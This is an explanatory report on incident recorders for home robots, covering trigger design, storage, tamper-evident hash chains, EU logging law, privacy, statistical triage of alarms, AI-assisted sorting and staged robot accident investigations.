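TRL (2022), a British transport research company, identified three kinds of trigger for these vehicles. A safety-system trigger fires when an airbag deploys or, in newer versions, when a system such as emergency braking or stability control activates. A hard-braking trigger fires when deceleration reaches a set level. A last-stop trigger fires when the vehicle stays still for an extended time, as it might after a crash.

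Lorries also stand still for long periods in normal use, such as overnight. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R HD-EDR*, the United States complained that European members had ignored repeated concerns about technical flaws in the last-stop trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 169* shows that in January 2025, after the rule existed, the group received a proposal to adjust the trigger because it was wearing out memory. Flash memory can be written to only a limited number of times.

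The trade associations OICA (vehicle makers) and CLEPA (parts suppliers) went further in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They called all three kinds of trigger unreliable as signs of a crash and said sudden deceleration was too sensitive for storing data over several months. They would accept a detected collision as a trigger, together with either an optional airbag-system trigger or a new independent one. Their members would pay for more recording, but the technical complaint is plausible because lorries brake hard and park far more often than they crash.

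Car makers must choose how severe an event has to be before the recorder saves it. If the recorder saves only clear collisions, it may miss one with a pedestrian. If it saves every hard stop, it fills up with ordinary driving and may overwrite an earlier crash. Robot makers face the same choice, but the force of a contact is also a poor guide to its seriousness. A robot's finger in someone's eye may register less force than a bump against a sofa. Several kinds of trigger will therefore usually work better than one force threshold. The recorder could save data after an alarm from the monitor, an emergency stop, a fall, a remote takeover or a complaint from someone in the room.

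### How much data the recorder has to keep

Consider a home robot with four cameras, each producing 4 megabits of compressed video a second. Eight bits make a byte, so together they produce 2 megabytes (MB) a second. Joint data add 0.24 MB a second, which is enough for 30 joints with four 4-byte readings each, 500 times a second. Over a ten-hour day:

2.24 MB × 36,000 seconds = 80,640 MB, or about 81 GB

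If the robot saves only twenty 14-second windows:

2.24 MB × 280 seconds = 627 MB, or about 0.6 GB

This cuts the data by more than 99 per cent, from 81 terabytes a day to about 0.6 across the fleet of 1,000 home robots. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, one robot's full day of data would take about nine hours to send, and its saved windows about four minutes. Twenty windows a day also leave room for false alarms, because a monitor checking 200 tasks a day could flag one run in ten without exceeding the limit.

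This saving means the recorder can miss causes that come well before the trigger. A robot might put a glass down too close to the edge of a table, and someone might brush it off 20 minutes later. If the sound of breaking glass triggers the recorder, the clip shows the glass falling but not the robot putting it there. Late alarms, like those in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulation, cause the same problem. At ten steps a second, a delay of 90 steps is nine seconds, so a seven-second window would start too late.

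The recorder doesn't keep events that set off no trigger. If a guest says the next day that the robot came into the bedroom, there may be no recording to check. The recorder also discards nearly all normal runs, which an engineer would want for comparison. If a clip shows the hand shaking before a drop, an engineer will find it hard to tell whether the shaking matters without knowing how often it happens when nothing goes wrong. Keeping a few randomly chosen time windows each day would help.

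The robot can store more data than it can send. A 128 GB memory card can hold a full day of video from all four cameras, so the robot could keep that day in its ring buffer and copy out only the triggered windows. If a resident presses a "that was wrong" button, the recorder could then save the previous half hour instead of the previous seven seconds. Joint data take up less space, at about 8.6 GB a day, and a maker could keep them for much longer than video. The drawback of a full-day buffer is that every robot then carries a day of footage from inside someone's home.

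### How to protect the record

In many incidents, the company that holds the record also has the most to lose from it. Several protections are available, and each covers a weakness in the others.

The first is a one-way data feed. Winfield and colleagues require data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour. A physical one-way link also stops the robot's control system from reading or rewriting old records, although the control system can still send false data. The rule complicates one proposed use of the ethical black box, which is to let a robot answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break the rule if it consulted its own recorder for the answer. It could use a separate copy of recent data instead.

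The recorder also needs its own small battery, because an emergency stop may cut the robot's main power. The recorder must then run for at least another seven seconds to finish a 14-second window, plus the time to save it. For heavy vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) covers power failure and overwriting, and prohibits deactivating the recorder. Fire is also a risk in robots with large lithium batteries. In February 2026 the UN group discussed fire-resistant storage for vehicle recorders without reaching agreement.

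#### Hash chains and signatures

To detect later changes, engineers use a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, calculates it with a standard function called SHA-256:

hash of record i = SHA-256 (format version, i, hash of record i − 1, content of record i)

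Before calculating the hash, the software writes each record in one fixed format, with no stray spaces and the fields in alphabetical order, so that the same content always gives the same hash. It then forces the computer to write the record to storage immediately, to protect it from a power cut. A program that reads the log begins by checking every record, and stops at the first bad one, giving its line number and the reason it failed.

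If someone changes the force in record 500 from 140 newtons to 40, the record no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in record 501, so they would have to recalculate every later record too. The draft standard for the ethical black box lacks this protection. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves space for only 32 bits.

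A hash chain alone does not prevent tampering, because anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain with a short program, or cut off the last hour and leave a shorter chain that still passes every check. Digital signatures make this harder. A secure chip in the recorder holds a secret key and signs the latest hash at regular intervals, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the manufacturer can also use the secret key, it can sign a false log.

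#### Copies and access

Sending the robot's latest hash every few minutes to an insurer, a consumer body or a public authority would close most of this gap. If the manufacturer later rewrote the log, the new hashes would not match those already sent.

*Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) tried a version of this with a shared ledger, a record that many computers hold jointly. The robots forwarded either their messages or only hashes of them. For group decisions, the design needs at least 3f + 1 of the more powerful robots to tolerate f malicious ones, so it takes four to tolerate one. This offers little reassurance if one company controls every robot, so at least some of the computers would have to belong to someone else.

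Sending only hashes keeps the footage private but does not preserve it. If the manufacturer deletes a video, the remaining hash can show that the file existed but not what it contained. For serious incidents, an outside party therefore needs an encrypted copy of the recording itself. None of these measures ensures that the data was accurate when recorded, so if a robot misreads a red light as green, the hash chain will preserve that error.

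The last step is to decide who may read the record and to log each access. For driverless vehicles, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that DSSAD data must be retrievable through a publicly available standard interface, whether stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when someone switched the driving system on or off, with access to the exact times limited to protect personal data. Home robots have no equivalent interface, so a household usually depends on the manufacturer to open the file.

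### Legal duties to record

In the EU, the main duties for robots are in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. They are design requirements, so they fall on the manufacturer. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU rules cover, so the maker of a home humanoid will have to establish whether its product counts as an excluded appliance.

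According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its settings, whether legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 adds two retention periods:

- The log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload.
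- If the machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, it must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must ensure that these data survive for one year after collection.

The one-year rule covers safety decisions, such as whether a speed limiter allowed a movement, but does not mention the camera image, the resident's instruction or the outcome. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a robot whose model was trained before delivery and has not changed since.

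The different retention periods matter in a dispute. Suppose a robot receives an update on March 1, 2027 and injures a visitor the same day. If the visitor sues 18 months later, the manufacturer must still have the record of the software version, but it may already have deleted the record of safety decisions. Both records are kept "exclusively" to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The regulation gives the visitor no right to see them. On a strict reading, the manufacturer could not use them to improve the robot either, so it may need a separate record, with its own legal basis, for that.

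A draft European standard, prEN 50742, deals with protecting machines against corruption of their software and data. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists designing logging and evidence collection among the standard's uses and says an annex relates the standard to the regulation. The standard may give manufacturers the technical detail that the law leaves out.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act has a broader purpose. As Better Regulation reproduces it, the logs of a high-risk AI system must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor it after sale and in use. The entries in the table above could satisfy much of this. But the EU has removed machinery from the Act's high-risk rules, so Article 12 will apply to most robots only if they are high-risk for another reason. A security robot that identifies faces from a distance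 could qualify as high-risk, and its log would then have to include at least the start and end of each use and the database it checked the faces against.

### Keeping evidence and protecting people at home

A recording that helps someone injured by a robot may also show a guest undressing or a child's medicine. Sidhu and colleagues note that pseudonyms and aggregation may not protect people, because researchers have shown ways to reverse them. The layout of a home's rooms can identify a family even if the software blurs every face.

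One solution is to leave out sensitive data. The UN rules for ordinary car crash recorders exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time, according to EUR-Lex. This works reasonably well when an investigator takes the recorder out of a wrecked car, because the car and the date are already known. It would not work for a fleet of robots that send clips to a central server, because without a date nobody could match a clip to a software version or a resident's complaint.

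Removing detail from images can also remove useful evidence. A robot could store outlines of people instead of colour pictures, which might be enough to measure how close its arm came to someone. But in the Macau incident, a central question was whether the woman knew the robot was behind her. An outline might show which way she was facing but not that she was looking at her phone.

China's industry ministry proposed data rules for humanoid robots in December 2026, as part of a planned mandatory ethics standard. Global Times reported that the standard would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data such as face scans. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot when it is scrapped. Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would help link a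 recording to the right machine. The standard is one of nine, each with 18 months for development, and the public can comment from December 3 to 9, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). The final version is therefore unlikely before mid-2028.

Erasing the recordings when a robot is scrapped protects families' privacy if strangers buy the used parts. It could also destroy evidence, since a robot that has fallen downstairs or caught fire is likely to be scrapped soon afterwards. The final text would need an exception that lets an investigator copy the relevant recording first, or a company could lawfully erase the evidence against it. Consent is also a problem, because the owner can agree to recording when buying the robot, but visitors are recorded before anyone asks them.

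A company can delete video on time without breaking the hash chain if the designer keeps the two separate from the start. The chain should contain the hash of each video but not the video itself, so the rest of the log still passes every check after the footage is deleted. For the same reason, a robot should never publish raw messages from a home to a shared ledger, where deleting anything is very difficult.

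Different types of material can also be kept for different periods. In the table, only the one-year and five-year periods come from the Machinery Regulation. The others are examples of periods a company might set for itself.

| Material | How long to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording on the robot | One day, then overwrite | Gives residents time to notice damage or complain |
| Windows saved by a trigger | 30 days | Gives staff time to look at them |
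| Recording of an incident or complaint | Until any claim or investigation ends | Preserves the evidence for both sides |
| Data on safety decisions | One year after collection | Legal minimum for the robots it covers |
| Interventions and safety-software versions | Five years after each upload | Legal minimum |

A one-day limit on the full recording is a compromise. A visitor who notices a bruise two days after an incident will be too late to request the recording, but a week's buffer would hold seven times as much footage of the household, mostly from days when nothing went wrong. The company can reduce the harm to privacy by encrypting the buffer and letting nobody open it without a trigger or a complaint. It should also tell residents about the limit, because someone who doesn't know about it may not ask for the recording in time.

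## Sorting events for counting or for individual review

A fleet usually saves more recordings than its staff can watch before the storage period ends, so the operator needs triage, a procedure for deciding how much attention each event gets. Some events go to individual review, where a person or team examines one event closely. All events, reviewed or not, go into aggregate analysis, which counts events and compares rates over time, software versions or places. Counting a thousand dropped trays can show that the latest software drops trays more often than the previous version, but not why. Reviewing one of those drops can show why the hand opened.

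No common triage procedure exists yet. Sidhu and colleagues list standardising triage as an open problem, and point out that companies' triage is hard to compare without a shared classification.

### Six steps in order

A workable order is to discard clear false alarms, merge duplicates, rate the harm done, rate the harm that could have followed, check whether the event is of a new kind, and then decide whether to count it or review it individually. The easiest steps come first, so fewer events reach the steps that need judgement.

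An alarm is clearly false if separate evidence contradicts it, as when a force alarm comes from an arm whose motors were off. A reviewer's impression from a two-second glance is not enough. Discarded alarms leave the queue but stay in the log, because the operator needs them to calculate the monitor's false-alarm rate.

Grouping duplicates comes next, because one fault can set off many alarms. If a robot fails six times to pick up the same cup, it produces six alarms, and a reviewer should see them together. Duplicates can also badly distort counts in public databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search the OECD's monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, three individual cases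 remained. The monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a report published a week later may be counted as a new event.

A robot operator can do better, because it knows which robot, task and minute each alarm came from. The merged event should record the number of alarms and their highest severity. If the same fault appears in 40 homes, those are 40 events with one cause, and merging them would hide how many households it affected. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that rules for suppressing alerts be transparent and auditable, and never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

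The third step is to rate the harm done. Severity is one of seven mandatory items in the OECD's 29-item reporting framework. A four-level scale is enough for most robots: no harm, minor harm such as a bruise or a broken cup, serious harm, and death or a life-changing injury. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* also lists whether the harm is reversible and whether it could happen again. An event with an unknown outcome should count as serious until someone has asked the household.

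Aviation already has a way to rate events by their potential harm. Under the European risk classification scheme, set out in the *Cover Regulation* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, assessors determine the worst accident the event was likely to have led to and how close it came to that accident, regardless of the actual outcome. Severity depends partly on the size of the aircraft and how near it was to populated areas, according to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*. For a home robot, the equivalents would be what it was holding and who was within reach.

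The word "likely" is important here because even a dropped sock could kill someone who slipped on it at the top of the stairs. A rating based on every possible death would not separate serious events from minor ones. How close an event came to an accident depends on what prevented the accident. If a force limit stopped the arm as its designers intended, a safeguard worked, so the event was less close than one where only luck prevented an injury, such as a parent happening to walk in.

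Checking for novelty means looking for an earlier event with the same behaviour in a similar setting. This step is needed because fixed categories miss events that their designers did not foresee. *AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, gives the example of US banks, which had to report any transaction above $10,000, so criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later form with free-text fields and regularly updated categories was messier to analyse but much better at catching new schemes. A triage form for robots likewise needs a "none of the above" box where people can describe the event, and someone needs to read those descriptions.

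### What always goes to individual review

Some events need a reviewer however many others are waiting:

- **An injury**, including one that a resident reports and the sensors did not register.
- **Contact with a child**, however light, because a small child may be unable to describe what happened and a force limit set for adults may be too high.
- **An ignored stop command**, because the people nearby had lost their simplest means of control.
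- **A sign of tampering**, such as a break in the hash chain, because the rest of the record may then be false.
- **A kind of event not seen before**, because there is no earlier count to compare it with.
- **A near miss that could have caused serious harm.**

Near misses belong on the list because chance often decides whether the same behaviour injures someone. For example, a robot might leave a pan of hot oil with its handle over the edge of the worktop, where a child could pull it down. If one such pan in 50 burns a child, the operator gets about 49 warnings for every burn, but only if someone reviews events in which nobody was hurt.

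A list like this can grow until it includes everything. Frase and Dixon recommend collecting both frequent small problems and rare severe ones, but with different triggers and amounts of detail for each. In their example, a robot vacuum stuck on the stairs need not be reported at all. When a force limit works as designed 50 times a day, those events can be counted rather than reviewed individually, unless the number starts to rise.

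### Where published schemes disagree

Whether the pan of oil counts as a hazard or an incident depends on the scheme. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses the OECD's distinction between harm that happened and harm that might have, and counts near misses as hazards. The pan is a "serious hazard" under this scheme because the oil could have caused grave burns. The AI Incident Database, a public register, would count the same pan as an incident because its definition includes "near harm", as Mengesha and colleagues note.

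*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses three classes instead of two, illustrated with a self-driving car that fails to see a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, a weakness that could plausibly hurt someone later. Under this scheme, the Tallinn collision was a harm event. A delivery robot crossing there on red on an earlier night, with no bus coming, would have been a harm issue worth knowing about.

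The pan case is harder to classify. It is a near miss if the parent came in by chance, but perhaps only an issue if the parent checks the cooker every time the robot has used it.

Mengesha and colleagues classify trends rather than single events, starting from a question of the form "Among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many harmful events occur per period?" An operator might ask how many children suffer burns each year in homes where robots cook. The pan would not be included in that count, but it would be if the question were about pans left within a child's reach.

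The table compares the pan with a cup that a robot breaks in an empty kitchen.

| Scheme | Pan of oil, moved in time | Broken cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda | Serious hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Near miss, or possibly an issue | Harm event |
| EASA, adapted to robots | High risk | Low risk |
| Mengesha and colleagues | No class for a single event | No class for a single event |

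An operator that individually reviewed every OECD "incident" and only counted every "hazard" would review the cup event but not the pan event. This is an easy mistake to make, but it misuses the definitions, which are meant to help countries describe events in the same terms. The aviation approach suits triage better because it rates events without considering their outcomes. The OECD's terms are still useful for sharing events with others afterwards.

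The schemes also differ on harm without physical contact. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under harm to health, so the Macau robot that alarmed a woman in a narrow lane could count as having caused an incident. Hoffmann and Frase's version of their own scheme for the AI Incident Database has no category for psychological harm or privacy violations, both of which matter a good deal in a home. They say later editions may add these categories.

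### Sixty reviews for 290 alarms

In the earlier example of 1,000 home robots, a monitor that catches 90 of the day's 100 undesirable runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones gives the company about 290 alarms a day. In the hardest case, discarding and merging remove none of these, so if staff can review 60 a day, at least 230 go unreviewed. If the company deletes triggered recordings after 30 days, it will always hold about 6,900 that nobody will ever watch.

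Reviewing the first 60 alarms of the day would fill the list with events from breakfast time and miss the rest of the day. Reviewing the 60 with the highest scores is more sensible, but if some kind of event is scored too low, those events will never reach a reviewer and nobody will discover the error.

A better rule is to review everything on the must-review list and fill the remaining places at random. If 25 alarms are on the list, 35 places remain for the other 265 alarms, each of which has a 13 per cent chance of selection. Software should make the draw, since people tend to pick clips that look interesting or quick to review.

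The random sample also gives an estimate for the alarms that nobody watches. Suppose 9 of the 35 turn out to show undesirable behaviour. Then the estimate for all 265 is

265 × 9 ÷ 35 ≈ 68

One day's sample gives a wide margin of error, about 36 either way at 95 per cent confidence. If the proportion stays the same for a week, combining the week's samples narrows the margin to about 14 a day.

Sampling also offers some protection against mistakes in the earlier steps. If triage wrongly rates one kind of serious event as minor, and events of that kind happen once a day, a reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one within a week. If such an event happens only once, the chance is just 13 per cent, so sampling can't replace careful rating.

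After a bad update, the must-review list alone might exceed 60 events, and the company may be tempted to narrow the definition of "severe" until the list is short enough to review. It should decide beforehand who can call in more reviewers and who can withdraw the update.

### Counting events per hour of use

A raw count of incidents rises when robots become more dangerous, but also when more robots are in use or people report more. Analysts account for the amount of use by dividing the count by exposure, measured in hours, tasks or miles.

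Mengesha and colleagues show the difference between crash counts and crash rates for driverless cars in the United States. Reported crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles because the cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second.

The mileage for 2025 is partly guesswork. The researchers scaled up Waymo's published total using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. With either share alone, the rate would be roughly 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell under either estimate, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

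The framework defines four classes based on the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. The combined trend is "escalating" if harm per unit is rising while exposure is rising or steady, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is not. When exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per unit is rising or steady, and "receding" if harm per unit is also falling. Driverless cars were classed as mitigating even though the number of crashes nearly doubled, so reports that use the label should also give the count.

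Unlike these researchers, a robot company can have its machines log their own hours, but it still has to choose the right unit for its event rates. If an update makes robots do 25 per cent more tasks an hour and contacts with people per hour rise by 20 per cent, contacts per task fall by 4 per cent. An engineer may care about the rate per task, but a family that has the robot in the house all day will notice the rate per hour.

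### What no injuries can prove

At ten hours a day, the fleet reaches 240,000 robot-hours in 24 days. If nobody has been hurt by then, the injury rate could still be well above zero. Provided that injuries occur independently and at a steady rate,

chance of no injuries = e^(−rate × hours)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when the rate multiplied by the hours is about 3. The highest rate that the data leave open, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore 3 divided by the hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives

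3 ÷ 240,000 = 1.25 injuries per 100,000 hours

At that rate the fleet would injure about 46 people a year. To bring the limit down to one injury per million hours, the fleet would need to run for 3 million hours without an injury, which takes 300 days. Any major software update in that time weakens the result, because the robots behaved differently for some of those hours.

The calculation also assumes that the company learns of every injury. If it learns of only half, the limit doubles to 2.5 per 100,000 hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a clean record may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

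### Testing whether an update made things worse

Suppose the fleet normally has 12 contact events a week, and has 22 in the week after an update. The count varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. If the events occur independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing 22 or more when 12 are expected is about 0.6 per cent. That is good reason to pause the update and send all 22 events to individual review.

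The figure of 0.6 per cent is about right if 12 is an average over many months with similar use. If 12 is just the previous week's count, it is uncertain too. The chance that 22 or more of the two weeks' 34 events would fall in the later week is then about 6 per cent, which makes the increase a much weaker warning.

Companies also tend to watch many counts at once. A company that tracks 50 kinds of event will see a result this unusual about once every three weeks, even if no update changes anything. It can require stronger evidence before acting, or respond to the first signal by checking the next week's data for that kind of event alone.

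Even a real increase may have a cause other than the update. If the update arrived in the first week of the school holidays, the robots may have bumped into more children because more were at home. The company can rule out that explanation by installing the update on a random half of the fleet and comparing the two halves over the same week, although each half will have smaller counts. The contact sensor and its threshold must also stay the same, or the company may be measuring a change in the monitor.

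### Estimating what the monitor misses

These counts leave out undesirable behaviour that did not set off an alarm. In the example, the monitor misses 10 runs a day among the roughly 199,700 it does not flag, or about one in 20,000. The direct way to find such misses is to review a random sample of unflagged runs. Software has to pick the sample the same day, before the robot overwrites the full recordings.

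Estimating the miss rate by reviewing a sample of runs takes a lot of work. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of containing no misses. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or about 600 a day, when the true number is 10. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two requires about ten misses, and so about 200,000 reviewed runs. A team that did nothing but review 60 runs a day would need more than nine years.

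Reviewers find them much more quickly by looking where misses are likely. Suppose half of the misses are among the 2,000 unflagged runs with the highest alarm scores. Reviewers would then find one miss for every 400 of those runs they watched. This improves the threshold, but it reveals little about events that the monitor scored very low.

Complaints from residents can help with those. In one study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate a total from two overlapping lists. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 90 events, residents report 20, and 18 are on both lists. The monitor caught 18 of the residents' 20, or 90 per cent, so the estimated total is

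90 × 20 ÷ 18 = 100

This gives an estimate of ten misses without anyone having to watch thousands of ordinary runs. But the method assumes the two lists are independent. A resident and a monitor can both easily notice a loud crash, while both may overlook a robot standing too close to a sleeping guest. In that case the true total is higher than the estimate.

### Letting an AI system do the sorting

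An AI model can rate all 290 alarms in minutes, and public databases already use such models. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reports in the AI Incident Database on 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Its ratings agree with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but MIT expects some misclassifications to remain. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it misses harm that builds up across many incidents.

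Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The model agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.56) on whether a report described an injury from a driverless car. It agreed with people less than they agreed with each other (0.51 against 0.80) on the narrower question of whether the harmful event itself had occurred. The second result is more worrying for triage, because injuries should be reviewed first.

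The test was small, with three people rating the car reports and a single run of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model is now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better. The model also read reports in which a journalist had already worked out what happened, while a 14-second clip of a kitchen comes with no such explanation.

If 25 severe events occur each day and the AI files 5 per cent of them as minor, it misfiles about 456 a year, of which the random sample would recover about 60. It is therefore safer to let the AI add events to the must-review list but not remove any that a fixed rule put there, such as a resident's report of an injury. Mengesha and colleagues also told their model to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" in doubtful cases. In triage, a person should review such cases.

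To measure the AI's errors, reviewers need to see events that it dismissed as well as those it chose. Mengesha and colleagues therefore drew their test sample from full matches, partial matches and rejected cases. They also hid the model's answers from the raters. A reviewer who sees the label "minor" may simply agree with it.

### People watching footage from homes

Sixty reviews a day come to 21,900 a year, or about 22 for each household in the fleet. Many of the reviewed clips show nothing wrong. In the sample above, 26 of the 35 randomly chosen alarms were false, and each false alarm led a stranger to watch a scene of someone's home life. Auditing unflagged runs is more intrusive, because almost every clip shows a robot behaving normally around people who have no reason to expect that anyone will watch them.

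Reviewers can often settle a case without watching video. Force and joint readings may show that the arm never touched anything, and an outline of the people in the room may show that nobody was near. Full video can then be a last resort, opened only for a stated reason. Sidhu and colleagues recommend limiting access by role, recording each access, and collecting only the data strictly needed for monitoring. A household could also receive the access record to see who watched what.

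An AI model running on the robot could do the initial sorting, so that fewer clips leave the home. But its mistakes would be harder to discover, because checking for them requires the footage kept private.

A company could ask for volunteers to have their unflagged runs audited. Volunteer households may differ from other households, perhaps by having fewer small children. Their consent also doesn't cover visitors. The company could get a first idea of how unusual the volunteers are by comparing their alarm rate with that of other households, which requires no extra footage.

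## Investigating a single incident

An investigation has to establish what happened, why, and what must change to prevent a repeat. *Robot Accident Investigation* takes these three questions from established practice in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Few of the 60 events that the example company reviews each day need the full procedure. A reviewer can close most broken-cup cases from the log in minutes, but a scald or an ignored stop command may take a team days or weeks.

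The full procedure has eight steps, and each has a common mistake.

| Step | Common mistake |
|---|---|
| Make people safe | Cutting the power while the robot is holding or supporting someone |
| Take the robot out of use | Restarting it to see whether the fault comes back |
| Freeze the logs and software version | Letting a software update overwrite the evidence |
| Collect witness accounts | Telling witnesses what the log shows before they describe what they saw |
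| Rebuild the timeline | Treating a gap in the log as proof that nothing happened |
| Test explanations by replay or simulation | Stopping at the first explanation that fits |
| Correct the causes | Blaming the person who was nearest |
| Check the correction before return to service | Testing it only on the recording of the incident |

### Securing people and evidence

Freeing someone from a robot can require technical knowledge. RoboTIPS (2025), a British research project, staged robot accidents with volunteers and asked investigators to explain them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer lift loads. In the scenario, the paramedic could not move the wearer's injured arm because the device was stiff, and removing it took some time.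 Makers should therefore tell owners and emergency crews how to release a person when the power is off.

The robot then has to stop working, since each further task overwrites part of its ring buffer. The company must also decide whether other robots with the same software can keep working. A narrow restriction, such as a temporary ban on carrying hot drinks, may be enough during the investigation.

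A lawsuit over a Tesla crash shows how easily evidence can disappear. In April 2019 a car whose driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran off the end of a road in Florida, killed a young woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the car immediately uploaded its record of the collision to Tesla and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the company's copy too, although Tesla later told the court that its servers had held the data all along.

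Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician testified that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. An expert witness for the victims' side said that switching the unit on endangers the evidence because it starts automatic processes, which can include a software update, on the storage that holds it. In 2024 a hacker working for the victims' side found the record within minutes on a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's contents. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable for the crash.

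For a home robot, the equivalent precaution is to block updates and remote deletion, copy the storage without starting the robot, and ask the company in writing to keep its own copy. The company must also keep a working copy of the model that was running, because nobody can replay the incident from the version number alone.

### What logs and witnesses each supply

In the first accident that RoboTIPS staged, an elderly resident lay on the kitchen floor while a care robot wandered about without calling for help. Five colleagues from a robotics laboratory in Bristol played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager in the April 2022 pilot, according to a blog post by Alan Winfield, one of the project's researchers. Only the resident knew the whole plot, so the others could give honest accounts of what they saw. Two investigators inspected the scene and the robot,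 a Pepper humanoid, read its recorder and interviewed all five. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was not always reliable. A different pair, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, also succeeded in the full version that July.

For the second case, in June 2023, RoboTIPS staged only the investigation, because it would not act out psychological harm to a child. In the scenario, a girl had become dependent on a toy robot dog, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The investigators identified the cause from testimony and the recorder's data.

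The exoskeleton accident, staged in February 2024, shows most clearly what each kind of evidence can provide. Volunteers played Paul, who wore the exoskeleton in a warehouse; Mike, his co-worker and supervisor; a second supervisor; a senior manager; and a paramedic. An expert played the manufacturer's representative. In the scenario, Paul and Mike scuffled, and Mike fell. Paul then kept lifting boxes alone, and one hit him in the face.

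The recorder stored 12 values once a second. All of them dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had indeed disconnected it. Only the witnesses could describe the argument, the manager's advice to take a break, and Paul's decision not to wait for a replacement supervisor.

The investigators never established whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor readings. The recorder took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove. A broken recorder could also have produced the zeros in the log, so Winfield and colleagues recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is powered up and working.

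Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more precise questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened. One way to avoid this is to interview each witness twice, first for a free account before anyone opens the log, and then with specific questions based on it.

Interviewers also need to translate witnesses' descriptions of a robot into what it did. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, warn that witnesses may call a robot "shy", a word people wouldn't use for an aircraft's flight controls. An interviewer should ask what the robot did that looked shy, such as stopping short or turning away.

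The staged accidents support using logs and witnesses together, but they do not measure how much the recorder helped, since no team worked without one. The witnesses in the pilot were also unusually well informed. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020, *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*) had planned to recruit a neighbour with no robotics background and a real healthcare professional. The Pepper followed a predefined program, so its investigators did not have to explain the behaviour of a learned model.

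### Why a log rarely explains a learned decision

A learned model's output depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted together during training, so an investigator cannot trace an action to a written rule such as "turn left if an obstacle is within 30 centimetres". The log can show the camera image the model received and the movement it produced, but not why that image led to that movement.

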